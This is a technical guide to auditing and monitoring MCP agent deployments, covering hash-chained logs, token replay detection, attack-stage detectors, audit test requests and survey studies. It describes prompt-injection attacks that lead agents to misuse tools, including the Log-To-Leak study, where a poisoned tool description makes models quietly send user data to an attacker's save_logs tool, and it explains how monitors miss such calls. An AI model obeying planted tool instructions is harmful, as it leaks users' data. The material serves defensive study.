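If the attacker changes `delete_document` in record 2 to `fetch_document`, an auditor who recomputes the hash gets a different value, say `77d0`, while the log still contains `3c07`. If the attacker also replaces the hash in record 2, the new hash doesn't match the one in record 3.

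But the hash function is public, so the attacker can recompute every later record and produce a chain with no visible fault. To prevent this, the operator must regularly copy the latest hash to a place the attacker can't reach, such as a system under a different administrator. An auditor can then compare the copy with the log.

| What the attacker does | The chain alone | The chain with an outside copy of `e5b2` |
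|---|---|---|
| Edits record 2 | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
| Edits record 2 and recomputes records 2 and 3 | Looks valid | Exposes the change, because the last hash is no longer `e5b2` |
| Deletes record 3 | Looks valid, and ends at `3c07` | Exposes the deletion |
| Stops the server from writing a record at all | Looks valid | Looks valid |

If the operator copies the hash once a minute, an attacker can rewrite at most the last minute's records without being caught. An operator who runs many instances of a server also needs a separate hash chain for each instance, or one collector that puts all the records in order.

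A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when the server wrote it. A compromised server can log a false user and hash that record correctly. Guda and colleagues prove that an automated check passes a case exactly when its log meets their five rules, which cover matters such as permissions and the use of current policies. They state that the proof assumes that the log is tamper-evident, that the permission system gives correct answers, that each record has all the necessary fields, and that every tool call goes through the logging code. Even if these assumptions hold, the log may accurately record a wrong decision.

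They consider the main failure in practice to be a tool call that bypasses the logging code. A forgotten script that contacts a service directly leaves no record in the chain, so the chain has no gap and the check may pass. The downstream service may still have logged the request, so an auditor has reason to compare its records with the chain even when every hash matches.

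## Recognising impersonation and replay in the logs

Calls made with a stolen token leave much the same record as the user's own calls, so an investigator looks for inconsistencies, such as one token arriving from two places, and then checks whether harmless events could explain them.

### Signs and their innocent explanations

| Attack | Sign | Log that holds it | Innocent events that look the same |
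|---|---|---|---|
| Token used at the wrong server | A call whose `aud` value names another server | MCP server | A client with an outdated server address; an authorization server that gives every token one default audience |
| Stolen access token | One token ID from two source addresses within the token's lifetime | MCP server or gateway | A laptop that moves from office Wi-Fi to a phone connection or a VPN; a hosted assistant that sends calls from many addresses |
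| Reused code or refresh token | A second attempt to redeem a value that the server has retired | Authorization server | A client that lost the first reply and tried again |
| Hijacked state handle | A handle from a user who doesn't own it | MCP server | A colleague who copied a basket ID from a shared chat; one person with two accounts |
| Tool description changed after approval | A new definition hash under a known tool name | Host or gateway | An ordinary update; a tool list that varies with the user's permissions |
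| Confused deputy | A new client registration, then an authorization code for a user with no consent record in between | Proxy or authorization server | A company application that an administrator approved for all staff |
| Code or secret sent to the wrong authorization server | A token request to an unexpected host | Host, or the network's outgoing proxy | A login provider with a separate domain for tokens, such as Google; a newly added server |

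A wrong audience is one of the clearest signs, but a server refuses such a token only if it checks the audience. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of the official TypeScript SDK published an advisory, CVE-2026-111771, for servers that accept tokens issued for another service. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), operators have to both upgrade and change a setting to fix the flaw. On an affected server, the attack appears in the log as an ordinary successful call, so an auditor should search accepted calls as well as refusals for foreign `aud` values.

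An alert about a reused refresh token can point to the wrong person. If the thief redeemed the token first, the log record that triggers the alert contains the victim's address, so the investigator has to check where the first redemption came from.

Servers can easily miss a hijacked handle. When a server stores data under both the user and the handle, looking up another user's handle finds nothing, just as looking up an expired or mistyped one does. To distinguish these cases in its logs, the server needs a separate list of the handles it has issued and their owners.

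A consent record doesn't rule out a confused deputy attack. A log of the attack on Square's server would contain one, but it would come from the researchers' browser, not the victim's. The proxy should therefore log which browser session the approval came from and which one was used to finish the login.

### A replay traced through eight records

The records below are invented and continue the board deck example, in which a user's desktop assistant holds a one-hour token, shortened here to `5f0c`. The file store keeps its documents with an outside storage service and obtains its own token through token exchange. An engineer has turned on a debugging log at the file store that, unlike the audit log, keeps complete request headers.

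| Line | Time (UTC) | Log | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:12 | Authorization server | Issues token `5f0c` for `user-4821` to the desktop assistant at 203.0.113.24; expires at 10:00:00 |
| 2 | 09:31:05 | Host | User asks for the board deck; trace `7c1e` |
| 3 | 09:31:07 | File store | `fetch_document`, "Q3 board deck"; token `5f0c`; from 203.0.113.24; trace `7c1e`; completed |
| 4 | 09:36:40 | Log archive | Account `support-2` downloads the file store's debugging log for 09:00 to 09:35 |
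| 5 | 09:44:31 | File store | `fetch_document`, "Salary review"; token `5f0c`; from 198.51.100.77; no trace; storage request 88213; completed |
| 6 | 09:44:32 | Storage service | Request 88213: reads `salary-review.xlsx` for `user-4821`, with the file store acting for them |
| 7 | 09:52:10 | File store | `fetch_document`, "Travel policy"; token `5f0c`; from 203.0.113.24; trace `41d8`; completed |
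| 8 | 10:03:18 | File store | `fetch_document`, "Merger shortlist"; token `5f0c`; from 198.51.100.77; refused, token expired |

Suppose an alert reports that one token has arrived from two addresses. The investigation might go like this:

1. The investigator searches the file store's log for token `5f0c` and finds lines 3, 5, 7 and 8.
2. She compares them with the host's log. It contains a user request for line 3 and another for line 7, but none for lines 5 and 8.
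3. She follows request number 88213 from line 5 to line 6 and learns which file left the storage service.
4. She looks for anyone who could have read the token between 09:00 and 09:44, and finds line 4.
5. She searches the logs of the company's other MCP servers for the same token, since a thief may have tried it there too.

If the logs are intact, they prove that the file store accepted the same token from two addresses and sent the salary review to the second address. They also prove that the storage service released the file on the user's authority, and that the attempt to get the merger shortlist failed.

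Somebody other than the user probably made the call in line 5. The addresses alternate within minutes, which would be odd for a laptop that had simply changed networks, and the host has no matching request. But the user could have copied the token into their own script. Line 8 is consistent with a thief who has the access token but can't renew it, although legitimate clients also sometimes send an expired token before renewing it.

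The source of the leak is even less certain. The debugging log contained the token, and the replay began eight minutes after the download, but malicious software that had copied the token from the user's laptop could have produced the same call. Even if the token came from the download, the person who downloaded the log may have been using a stolen `support-2` account. No record shows what happened to the salary review after it left the file store.

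With one log missing, the picture changes as follows.

| Missing log | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|
| File store | The replay itself. The storage service's log shows a normal read for the user, coming from the file store |
| Host | The evidence that the user didn't ask for the document, so line 5 could be the user on another connection |
| Storage service | Independent confirmation of what the file store read. A compromised file store could have read more than it logged |
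| Authorization server | When and to which client the token was issued, and whether anyone tried to renew it |
| Log archive | Any lead on how the token leaked, though the replay is still visible |

The file store's log matters most because only that log contains the thief's address. The storage service receives the request from the file store, so its log doesn't contain this second address. The token ID matters too, because if the file store had logged only the user's name, the two addresses could have belonged to that person's laptop and phone, each with its own token.

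Missing records can also mean that nothing happened. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue signed receipts for an agent's actions, so that the agent's owner doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports. The paper acknowledges that an owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted outside the system. Regular receipts from a fixed group of services might reveal a gap, but the first version of the design doesn't include them.

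### Replays that leave almost no trace

If the thief's program runs on the user's own laptop, line 5 has the same source address as line 3, and the only sign of theft is that the host's log has no matching request. If the program controls the assistant, the host will log a request too, and all the records will match. A thief on the same office network is nearly as hard to spot, because computers in an office often share one public address.

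A host, a server and a downstream service can each keep a log, so Shen and colleagues go too far when they write that attackers who work through an agent leave no recoverable log evidence without a dedicated MCP proxy. Their claim is closer to the truth for an attacker on the victim's machine, because even a proxy would log that attacker's calls as the victim's own.

A replay can pass for normal use, even from another machine, if the token belongs to a trusted integration. The Hacker News' *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (2026) describes such a case involving Drift, a sales tool with access to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Attackers obtained Drift's refresh tokens and used them to enter the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The tokens were genuine and the customers had approved the integration, but the attackers then exported data in bulk and searched it for passwords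 and access keys, which could have given them away. The article also reports research by the security company Material Security in which 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor integrations' access at scale.

Attackers recently breached Mittwald, a German web host, through an MCP server it ran so that customers could connect AI assistants to its control panel. An attacker exploited a flaw in the server, and *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used it. Anyone holding a token could open the control panel with that customer's rights, without a password or second factor. Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects.

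The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026. He then behaved much like an ordinary customer for several days, registering test accounts and using the platform's extensions. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November. An attack within minutes of registration stands out in hindsight, but Mittwald told customers that he had deliberately hidden his preparations among normal actions.

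Only seconds passed between some steps of the attack on Mittwald, and the company's managing director concluded from this that the attacker had used AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the company gave no other evidence and that ordinary scripts are fast as well. The timestamps are good evidence of automation but don't show what kind. According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), a second attack on the night of 11 to 12 November led the company to shut down its control panel and SSH access again.

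### Reading calls as a sequence

A check on a single call can't detect a pattern that only emerges over several calls. Downloading one contract is normal, but it is unusual for a user to download 400 in ten minutes from an address they have never used before. To detect this, the software must keep a record of earlier calls.

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested a system that gives each of an agent's actions a risk score before it happens. The system approves actions that score up to 39, sends those from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies anything higher. Fernandez compared the system with and without memory of earlier requests. In one test, an agent requested the same money transfer 500 times, with a base score of 35. Without memory, the system approved all 500. When it added points for repetition, it approved two, sent eight to a person, denied three, and then blocked the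 remaining 487 in a cooldown period.

In another experiment, Fernandez replayed a transfer request involving a sensitive account. The request had a base score of 55, which the system raised by 15 points to 70 after three matching requests within five minutes.

| Case | Requests | Sent to a person | Denied | Blocked by cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied normal requests | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same request in sequence | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
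| Same request from five workers at once | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Same request with a different account each time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The "Token Replay Attack" experiment is weaker evidence about token theft than its title suggests. The system sent the first three repeated requests to a person because the transfer was sensitive, not because it had noticed a replay. The normal requests had a score of zero, so they differed from the replays in risk as well as repetition. Each repeated request had a fresh signature, so the system was counting similar requests rather than detecting exact copies. An honest agent that kept retrying the same transfer would get the same response. The rule would also miss a thief who needed only one call. Fernandez acknowledges that the system keeps no record of one-time values and that an attacker can avoid denial by varying the request.

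Memory can also cause false alarms. In an earlier version, eleven harmless reads of public data within a minute raised the score of an unrelated, legitimate transfer from 50 to 70, so the system denied it. The revised version fixed this by counting requests separately for each action and resource, but an attacker who spreads requests over many resources can now make more of them before the system denies any.

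### ChainWatch

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, July 2026) proposes a proxy between the client and its servers that looks for the stages of an attack. The paper is a design specification, and nobody has yet built the system or tested it on data.

The design assigns each call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (the attack spreads to other servers or agents) and exfiltration (data leaves). The proxy can't observe the stage directly.

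1. It turns each call into 20 numbers. They describe the type of tool, how sensitive the inputs are, whether data move between servers, the timing, and suspicious features of the output such as a changed definition hash.

2. It uses a hidden Markov model to infer the stages. For calls v₁, v₂, … and possible stages s₁, s₂, …, the model calculates

   P = π(s₁) · B(s₁, v₁) · A(s₁, s₂) · B(s₂, v₂) · …

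Here π is the probability of starting in a stage, B is the probability that a stage produces such a call, and A is the probability of moving from one stage to the next. A sequence of stages with a high P fits the calls well.

3. It applies five rules to the last ten calls.

| Rule | Pattern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reconnaissance, then immediate access to sensitive data | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data in use across two or more servers | Warning |
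| R3 | A late-stage read, then a network call carrying that data within five calls | Blocks the call |
| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A configuration change at stage 4 or later | Blocks the call |

Narayan and colleagues trace five attacks from the literature through the design. In one, an attacker steers a banking agent through `get_balance` (stage 1), `list_payees` (stage 2), `add_payee` (stage 4) and `transfer_funds` (stage 6). Rule R4 would trigger a warning at the third call, and R3 would block the transfer. The other four are a planted GitHub issue that steals private code, the WhatsApp attack, an agent that rewrites another agent's configuration, and a search for login credentials.

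These traces are illustrations, not results. The researchers chose the stage labels and feature values themselves, and the probabilities in A are provisional until somebody can estimate them from labelled attack data, which existing benchmarks don't provide. The banking example doesn't match R3, which requires a late-stage read, because both of its reads come early. The WhatsApp trace ends with a call to a tool named `redirect_all_messages`, whereas in Invariant Labs' demonstration the model called the honest server's ordinary `send_message` tool, which would be harder to distinguish from normal use.

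The researchers also expect R2 to cause false alarms in companies whose normal work spans several services. The proxy's position is a bigger problem for detecting token theft, because the proxy sits beside the victim's client and never handles the calls that a thief sends from another machine. Detecting those calls requires the same kind of analysis at the MCP server or over combined logs. In version 2026-07-28, which has no protocol sessions, the software would also have to group calls by token or trace.

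### An extra call behind a correct answer

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that adds one tool call at the end of a task without changing the answer, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. The attacker's server offers a tool named `save_logs`, and the attacker writes in the description of one of the server's tools that company policy requires the model to log every interaction before it replies. The model does the user's task and then sends the attacker the user's question, the name of the last server it used, that server's response and its own answer.

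Hu and colleagues ran 555 requests on five servers, including GitHub and PayPal, with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In two of the 20 server-model combinations, GPT-5 could not make valid tool calls. In the other 18, the extra call appeared in 62.64% to 100% of runs. In 16 of those, the share of tasks completed changed by at most 6.63 percentage points, but it fell by about 20 points for GPT-5 on GitHub and on the mapping service Mapbox. The attack also worked in the Cursor and Claude Desktop applications with newer models, though these were single demonstrations.

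The attack appears in the trace as a call that the task didn't need, with another server's data in its inputs. Searching for an exact copy of that data may miss the attack, since the model can shorten or reword what it sends. A genuine logging tool that the company installed on purpose can look the same, so the host needs a list of approved logging tools. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping audit logs that preserve the order of calls and requiring separate authorization before data moves from one server to another, but they didn't test these controls.

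Checking tool descriptions in advance worked poorly. One detector flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also 136 of 159 harmless ones (85.53%), because ordinary descriptions also include instructions on when to use a tool. If 1% of descriptions were malicious, a flagged description would have only a 1.06% chance of being malicious.

### Why most alerts are false

Replays are rare among ordinary calls, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's servers handle a million calls, of which ten are replays. A detector that catches 90% of the replays and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest calls would raise about 1,000 false alerts and nine correct ones.

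- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real replays. At five minutes each, checking them all would take staff about 84 hours, and they would probably stop checking carefully long before they finished.

| Replays caught | Honest calls flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
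| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Flagging fewer legitimate calls changes the result far more than catching every replay, which barely affects it. Published detectors can have rates far from those in this table. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, had a false-alarm rate of 66.7% on harmless data.

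Combining signs can remove most false alerts. Suppose the detector flags calls whose token arrives from a second address, and the software checks whether the host has a matching request. If this check keeps 90% of the real replays and 1% of the false alerts, about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The calculation assumes that the two signs have unrelated innocent causes. A mobile app that changes networks often and doesn't send its records to the company's log would produce both signs.

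Raising one alert per token instead of one per call also helps. If all ten replays used the same stolen token, the staff need to recognise the attack only once, and an employee on an unreliable connection produces one false alert instead of dozens.

A server can raise an alert for every token issued for another audience and every use of a retired refresh token. Both checks follow exact rules, so they need no statistical threshold, and honest clients rarely trigger them. Changes of address and unusual timing are better kept for alerts that combine several signs and for searches after an incident. The NSA recommends sending MCP logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring, where developers can help security staff distinguish unexpected tool calls from normal ones. For the salary review, the quickest check would be to ask the user whether they had requested it.

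## Testing a deployment for these weaknesses

An audit begins with steps that change nothing. The auditor lists the servers and clients, records their protocol versions, reads the public metadata and watches an ordinary login. The auditor then sends requests that a correct server should refuse. These requests come last because they might change something.

### Finding the servers and clients

The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every deployed MCP agent and tool, with its version and patch history, and scanning the network for servers that nobody approved. Servers may change ports, so it advises repeating the scan and comparing each report with the last. A network scan misses local stdio servers, so the auditor has to look for them in the hosts' configuration files on employees' computers.

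The inventory should also list each client's software development kit (SDK), because the flaw in the official Python SDK affected clients but not servers. For remote servers, the auditor should check that the domain still has its original owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that Ox Security looked up 5,095 hostnames from three public registries and found that more than 2% no longer resolved, and some were for sale. Whoever buys one can get a valid certificate for it and receive calls from every client still configured to use it.

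Keeping a server's address unpublished is poor protection, because strangers search for servers too. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors attacks on the internet, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. It found that somebody had been systematically searching the host for MCP servers and AI assistants' configuration files.

In protocol versions through 2025-11-25, the client proposes a version in the opening handshake, and the server normally accepts it if supported. The auditor should try each published version and run the tests under the oldest one the server accepts, since an attacker can choose that version too.

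### Reading the metadata and watching a login

Suppose the file store's authorization server publishes this metadata:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://auth.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/token",
  "registration_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/register",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256", "plain"]
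}
```

The issuer in the metadata document is correct if it matches the address used to look it up. The document lists a registration endpoint, so anyone may be able to register a client. With the `plain` method, the PKCE challenge is the verifier itself, so someone who sees the login URL can redeem a stolen code. The document doesn't advertise support for the `iss` parameter, so clients can't count on receiving it.

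Some findings depend on which version of the Model Context Protocol the server uses. Under version 2025-06-18, a server that refuses a request because it has no token must include the address of its own metadata in the refusal. Version 2025-11-25 lets the server publish the metadata at a standard location instead.

Metadata can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found 50 servers that advertised a registration endpoint but did not support registration.

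The auditor then logs in with a test account and records the traffic with a proxy such as Burp Suite. The recording shows whether the client sends an S256 challenge and a `resource` parameter, what audience and lifetime the token has, and whether the consent page displays the redirect hostname. Each later test should change only one part of this login, so the auditor knows what caused a refusal.

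### Permission and safety

The auditor needs written permission from whoever runs each system. A company can permit tests of its own MCP server but not of a login service that belongs to another company, and several tests send requests to the login service. A separate test copy avoids this problem if its settings match those of the live system.

Most tests need only two test accounts with invented data, and they should call only read-only tools. When the security company Knostic scanned the internet for MCP servers, it requested tool lists but never called a tool. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts, replayed only their own codes, and stopped once they had confirmed a flaw in a live server.

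Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further on other people's servers, using software that sent injection attempts to their tools and tried to make the servers contact the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The study excluded denial-of-service tests and kept no credentials or user data. Even with these precautions, an auditor should not run similar tests without the operator's explicit agreement.

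Test software can itself be a risk. The NSA cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, that let attackers run code until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The auditor should run such tools on an isolated machine without production credentials. Afterwards, they should delete the test clients, revoke the tokens and check that the refused requests appear in the logs.

### Eight requests that should fail

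Four of these tests go to the MCP server, three to the authorization server and one to the client.

| Test | Request | Correct response | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | `tools/list`, then a harmless `tools/call`, without an `Authorization` header | Status 401 | Anyone who can reach the server can use its tools |
| Expired token | A call with a test token, several minutes after its `exp` time | Status 401 | A stolen token keeps working |
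| Wrong audience | A call with a valid token that the same issuer created for another server | Status 401 | Another server that receives a user's token can use it here |
| Altered redirect address | A login with a real client ID and a redirect address on the auditor's site | An error, and no redirect to that site | An attacker's link can collect authorization codes |
| Missing PKCE | A login without a challenge | An error, and no code | Somebody who intercepts a code may be able to redeem it |
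| Reused code | The same code and verifier again, after a successful exchange | An `invalid_grant` error, and no token | A copied code and verifier produce new tokens |
| Another user's handle | A call from test account B with a handle that belongs to account A | The same error as for a handle that never existed | Knowing the identifier is enough to reach the data |
| Wrong issuer | A login response with a false `iss` value, from a test authorization server | The client stops before it sends the code | The client is open to a mix-up attack |

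Authorization is optional in MCP, so when a server has none, the auditor has to ask whether the operator meant it to be public. PortSwigger's testing guide, *MCP server vulnerabilities*, warns that a server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. The auditor should log in as an ordinary user and try to call an administrator's tool by name. PortSwigger also lists authentication that fails open, where an error in the check lets the request through. A simple test for this is to send a malformed token.

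The audience test needs a control. The token must work at its own server and include the scope that the target requires. Otherwise the target may refuse the token for another reason, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the target checks the audience. A 403 status with an `insufficient_scope` error suggests that the target refused the token because of its scope.

The auditor should test small changes to redirect addresses as well as large ones. Zhou and colleagues found 15 servers that accepted a completely different domain and 13 with weaker faults, such as accepting an IP address in decimal form or a path that didn't exist. A different port on `localhost` is not necessarily a fault, since the newest draft on client metadata documents allows it. The auditor should also review existing registrations and try to register a new client with an outside redirect address.

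An authorization server can accept a PKCE challenge but never check it, so the auditor should also try to redeem a code with the wrong verifier. When testing code reuse, it helps to send two exchanges at the same time, in case the server runs as several copies. The reuse test should come late because the server may respond by revoking the tokens.

The handle test has to cover reads and writes on every tool that accepts a handle. On older versions, the auditor tests session IDs instead. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* describes a scanner test for servers that accept a session ID without the login that created it. The auditor should also send the ID with another user's valid token, because attackers could exploit the Python SDK that way.

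The issuer test applies to clients that use version 2026-07-28. A client should also reject a response with no `iss` value if the metadata indicated that one would be included. In another test, which repeats the attack on the Python SDK, the auditor supplies metadata with a genuine issuer and login page but a token endpoint on the auditor's own server. A client can fail this test even if it compares `iss` correctly.

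### The Fudan-led study of 119 servers

The most thorough published test of MCP logins is the May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, led from Fudan University. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an opening handshake and counted the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP reply as live servers. In a random sample of 100, one was not an MCP server.

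Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered tools without a login, 2,312 (29%) used fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records.

The researchers tested only OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long.

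| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Duplicates | −387 |
| Turned out to need no login | −32 |
| Did not support registration after all | −50 |
| Failed to connect or run | −207 |
| Had strict company access controls | −316 |
| Returned a response without involving the user | −7 |
| Tested | 119 |

The researchers used VS Code Copilot as the client and recorded its traffic with a Burp Suite plugin. The plugin separated the client's login from any upstream login, then linked the messages within each login. It used the `state` value to match a request to its response, and the authorization code to match that response to the token exchange. Passive checks looked for faults in the recorded traffic, while active checks changed requests and sent them again. The researchers inspected consent pages and confirmed every reported flaw by hand.

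| Category | Flaw | Servers affected | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration: 115 servers (96.6%) | Anyone can register any redirect address | 114 | Active |
| | The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | Active |
| Delegated authorization: 18 servers (15.1%) | PKCE protects the client's login but not the upstream one | 12 | Passive |
| | An attacker can change a redirect address inside `state` | 7 | Active |
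| Open client environment: 102 servers (85.7%) | PKCE is optional, or `plain` is allowed | 81 | Both |
| | The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 | By eye |
| Common OAuth errors: 34 servers (28.6%) | The server accepts an altered redirect address | 28 | Active |
| | The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 | Passive |
| | A code works more than once | 6 | Active |

Every server had at least one flaw. The stated total is 325 flaws, but the nine counts add up to 335, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The plugin raised 379 alerts, of which 54 were false. Of the false alerts, 43 occurred because the plugin followed at most five redirects and some servers checked the address later in the chain. The reported recall of 99.69% means that the researchers found one flaw the plugin had missed, but it doesn't account for flaws that both missed.

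The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors and received nine CVE numbers, seven of them for malicious registration. The paper also describes one for the open customer database and one for a server that combined an altered redirect address with optional PKCE.

The 96.6% figure comes from 119 servers that all offered dynamic registration, so it does not apply to MCP servers in general. The most common flaw is registration without restrictions on the redirect address, so the selection largely explains the result. Fewer than half of the OAuth servers advertised dynamic registration. Excluding 316 servers with strict company controls probably removed some of the better-protected ones. To exploit an open registration endpoint, an attacker must still persuade someone to click a link and approve the login.

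The study predates version 2026-07-28, which deprecated dynamic registration and required clients to check the issuer. Its findings on PKCE and redirect addresses remain relevant, because the new version keeps those rules and a server with these flaws keeps them until its operator fixes them. None of the nine flaw types concerns a wrong audience, an expired token or another user's handle, so the study doesn't show how often servers accept replayed access tokens.

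### Counting exposed servers

Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization controls. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* describes another scan that found 1,862 servers without any login.

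Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services at 8,758 IP addresses on 28 April 2026, using its own internet scans. It reports that 89.4% used protocol version 2025-03-26 and calls that the latest stable version, although two newer ones existed by then. The share may partly reflect the version that the scanner proposed in its handshake. Padilla attributes a count of more than 21,000 endpoints in May to Censys, but the difference needs to be explained before it can be read as growth.

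In his or her own measurements in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, of which 91.8% had no OAuth login. That percentage includes servers that use fixed tokens or API keys. Padilla also left out servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, which would exclude many that did require a login. In the one run that recorded whether anyone could call a server's tools, 106 of 464 servers (23%) allowed it.

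Padilla also found that 193 of those 464 servers (41.6%) did not respond three days later. Some may have been temporarily unreachable, but an operator's list of outside servers can become outdated within days.

### What scanners find and miss

The NSA recommends four scanning tools (MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity) for finding servers with known flaws, unrestricted internet connections, no login or no approval. It gives no figures for their accuracy.

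Cisco's mcp-scanner did badly in an independent test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran it on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of the clean ones, so a flag was no evidence of tampering. The scanner checked only the tool list, and it missed reworded instructions and changes to a server's code. The test used the scanner's offline mode, which matches text against fixed rules, so the results may not apply to its other modes.

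The accuracy of source code scanners varies by type of flaw. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for 31 patterns and checked a sample of the results by hand. Findings of token passthrough were correct 79% of the time, because a token copied into an outgoing request is easy to recognise. Findings of command injection were correct only 17% of the time, because whether the flaw is real depends on what the program later does with the text. The scanner flagged passthrough in 98 servers. A manual check of 120 files it had not flagged found two real problems, both of them passthrough.

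Overall scores hide these differences. According to Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking MCP Security* that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, and they judged the signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. One reason for excessive alarms, according to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), is that another tool, MCPSafetyScanner, often flagged ordinary abilities, such as reading files, as evidence of compromise.

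A scanner that reads code or descriptions can't determine whether a live server rejects a token issued for a different audience, since that may depend on a setting. Only a test request can show this. Scanners are most useful for choosing which servers to test first.

### Benchmarks and misleading results

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *MCPSECBENCH*, a benchmark that tests AI applications against 17 attacks on hosts, clients, servers and the connection between them. They ran each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and on Cursor. Prompt injection always succeeded on Cursor and never on Claude Desktop. Two added protections stopped fewer than 30% of attacks on average.

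If none of 15 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 18% (at 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent). The applications have also changed since. At the connection level, the benchmark tests altering messages in transit and DNS rebinding, but not reusing a valid token. A good score therefore can't replace the eight requests above.

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, re-examined their own earlier experiment and found that its main result was false. They had tested whether hostile text in tool descriptions could make four small open models misuse tools. The grading software could record a successful attack only in runs marked as containing hostile text. A model that correctly used two tools for an authorised task therefore passed in a clean run but counted as compromised in a hostile one.

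Grading the same records by behaviour alone showed that 58 supposed attacks or attempts were ordinary completed tasks, leaving three real transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding. The 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 different requests, because the models gave the same output each time they received the same input. Some of the planned attack texts and defences never reached the models.

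Ahmed and Abbas propose changing only the label on a recorded behaviour and checking whether the grade changes. An auditor can ask a scanner's vendor for this check, along with the number of distinct test cases behind a published detection rate.

### Who audits, and how often

No single party can test the whole deployment. The operator can test its own servers and settings, SDK developers can fix faults for everyone who upgrades, and outside researchers find some of what both miss. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of about 300 official servers that used an AI-supported tool and found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects. A marketplace listing is not evidence that anyone has audited the code, since marketplaces accepted malicious servers in the 2025 study *Beyond the Protocol*.

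A single audit also goes out of date. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same, though this includes harmless rewording. The remote address moved to a different host for 370 servers (4.2%). Most of these moves were probably routine, but the client receives no notice of them. A company that uses 50 such servers could expect about two to have moved to a different host within the registry's first eleven months.

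Kraishan also found that half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release, and concluded that a typical review at installation is already out of date. That conclusion goes too far, since few users install a server on its first day, and developers often correct a new release within hours.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether a tool's description has changed. The auditor has to request the tool list from the server, preferably using an ordinary user's account as well as a test account, and compare each list's hash with the approved hash.

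Automated checks can run daily, and the slower tests can follow changes:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every day | Hashes of tool definitions, server addresses, a request with no token |
| New release of a server or SDK | All eight requests |
| Changed settings at the authorization server | Audience, redirect addresses, PKCE, reused codes, stored registrations |
| New owner, domain or login service | The inventory entry, metadata, a normal login, then all eight requests |
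| No known change for three months | All eight requests, and a new search for unapproved servers |

The three-month interval is a judgement, and a payment service has reason to choose a shorter one. If another company runs the server, the contract should give the operator the right to test it. Without that right, the operator can still compare tool definitions and addresses daily, but has to rely on the other company's word that it rejects tokens meant for someone else.
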